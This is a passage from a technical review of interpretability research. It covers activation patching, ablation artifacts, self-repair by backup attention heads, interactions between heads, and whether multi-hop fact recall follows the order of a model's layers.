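In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used patching to separate three ways a model can look up a fact in a prompt. In one example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The model could find the answer from the position of Tim's clause, from the name "Tim", or from a pointer it set up earlier to the word "tea". All three give "tea", and they would still agree if the prompt were edited to change what Tim loves.

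A second prompt pulls them apart. In it, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the internal vector at the last token of this prompt into the run on the original one:

| What the copied vector carries | Predicted answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|
| The position of the clause (second) | Jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | Ale |
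| A pointer to the answer (pie) | Pie |

The nine models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, used a mixture of the three mechanisms. In a Gemma model with 20 clauses in the prompt, position controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list but explained only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. A formula that combined all three mechanisms matched the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement. "Pie" was also the answer the model was about to give to the second prompt, so the copied vector might have contained the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. They needed a separate experiment to rule this out.

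Internal tests share some weaknesses with deletion tests. For example, how much a component seems to matter can depend on what replaces it. Jin and colleagues replaced the hidden reasoning vectors in a Llama model trained with CODI, another method for reasoning without written steps. Replacing them with average vectors changed 0.39% of the model's answers and random noise changed 1.40%, but zeros changed 36.91%.

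More than one proposed mechanism may agree perfectly with the results of internal interventions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough to search exhaustively. In one network, two incompatible algorithms each passed the intervention test perfectly in several locations.

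It is unclear how far this applies to large models. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation could still be acceptable if it predicts what a network does or lets people control the network. By that standard, a tester who wants to know whether the answer will change to match a changed link doesn't need a unique account of the computation.

### Self-repair

When researchers disable one component of a model, other components often compensate, an effect called self-repair. The disabled component then looks less important than it was, just as a sentence looks unimportant when researchers delete it but leave a copy elsewhere in the text.

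Attention produces one form of self-repair by simple arithmetic. The weights that a model gives to different positions always sum to 1, so removing one position increases the weights of the others. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give an example with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0:

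| Positions removed | New weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| First | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

The contrast is −1, as in the bridge example when either sentence is enough. The researchers found cases like this in every input they examined, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In those cases, removing the two largest attention scores together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. They acknowledge that the joint effect isn't always the right one to report, because that depends on whether the change under study would affect both positions. Blocking attention to a sentence, one of the replacements for deleted text, also shifts weight to the rest of the input.

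Whole attention heads can compensate for each other too. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", partly because three heads copy the name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing these heads changed the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", which was originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them along with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

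Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single heads in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant head. Their method measures how the effect of removing a head changes once the three main heads have been removed. When there is only one main head, this change is the interaction contrast with its sign reversed. The method's scores ranked a backup head above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage didn't reveal the backups, so the compensation was specific to the heads removed.

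The interaction still doesn't show what the backup components do. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that such components don't switch on when others fail. They say many of them constantly oppose the main component, and that removing its signal reduces this opposition. Removing the signal completely can't show whether the backups switch on or oppose the main component less, because it tests only one signal strength.

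Suppose a component contributes 0 normally and 1 after the main signal is gone. When half the signal remains, the component should contribute 0.5 if it responds in proportion to the loss, or 0 if it switches on only when the signal is nearly gone.

Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in steps in four models that judged statements true or false. Of the 81 downstream units they tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion, 52 of them by opposing the main signal. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test in the name-copying circuit also responded this way, all by opposing the signal. The fitted lines predicted intermediate strengths well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, but they concede that another smooth curve might fit too. The graded test narrowed down the mechanism much as changing a linking entity does for text.

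### ProxySPEX on attention heads

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, treating each head as either present or absent. They studied the 96 heads in three layers at a time, taken from the beginning, middle or end of the model. For each of 5,000 random masks, they set the missing heads' outputs to zero and measured accuracy on 120 history questions.

The ProxySPEX surrogate was useful for deciding which heads to remove. On the remaining questions, the reduced models selected with it were more accurate than those selected with an additive surrogate or by taking the best of 5,000 random sets. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in accuracy in the deeper layers than in the shallower ones.

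Part of the interaction within layers may come from the test itself. The researchers compensated for missing heads by scaling up the combined output of the remaining heads in the same layer. Removing one head therefore amplified the others, which can create an interaction even between heads with unrelated functions. The scaling was the same at every depth, so it doesn't by itself explain the increase in deeper layers.

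Measuring interactions between heads instead of sentences also leaves the computation undetermined. A positive interaction between two heads could mean that one uses the other's output. It could also mean that both raise the score of the right answer, but neither raises it enough alone to make it the top choice. Distinguishing between these explanations would require intervening on what one head passes to the other.

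### Whether hops follow the order of the layers

If a model answers a two-hop question by finding the bridge entity first, that entity should appear in its internal state before the answer does. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes many studies that support this two-step account, in which early layers identify the bridge and later layers use it. It also describes models that go straight from the first entity to the answer through a learned association. In one study, removing questions that such shortcuts could answer cut performance by nearly a factor of three.

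Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer network from scratch on artificial facts. The bridge entity could be decoded by layer 5, and the answer emerged in later layers. The answer survived when they replaced the bridge's vector with one for the same entity from a different fact, but not when they replaced it with noise, so the network was using the vector.

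The order was less consistent in pretrained models. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) decoded entities from the internal states of GPT-J-6B and Llama3-8B on questions that these models answered correctly. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity could be decoded at an earlier layer than the answer, but longer chains often reversed this order. For four-hop questions in Llama3-8B, the final answer could be decoded at the end of the question from layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity could be decoded at the subject's name only from layer 5.6.

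Liu and colleagues conclude that models recall many related facts at once and select among them later. However, decoding an entity doesn't show that the model used it, and an early answer could come from a direct association. The two studies also agree on two-hop questions, where both found the bridge entity first.

### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

The studies of layer order concern facts that models learned in training. In an interaction test on a document, the facts are sentences in the prompt, so the model can read the bridge entity instead of recalling it. Evidence about one case may not apply to the other.

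In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The models recalled each fact, but without written reasoning they did no better than chance when asked where Russ's spouse was born. They succeeded when both facts were in the same prompt or training document. They could also combine an invented fact with one they had learned in their original training.

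The internal representation of the bridge entity may explain part of the difference. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), fine-tuned models could state a new fact, but the second hop still used the old entity. The paper concludes that the new entity's internal representation has to resemble the one the model forms when it reads the entity in a text. In models trained to do this, putting the old entity back at the bridge cut success at combining the facts from 51–53% to 12–31%.

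Some questions require a model to combine a premise in the prompt with a fact from its weights. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tests this using a false premise that changes one link. This resembles changing a linking entity in a document, but a wrong answer is harder to interpret because the model may have failed to connect the facts, or it may have connected them using the link it learned in training.
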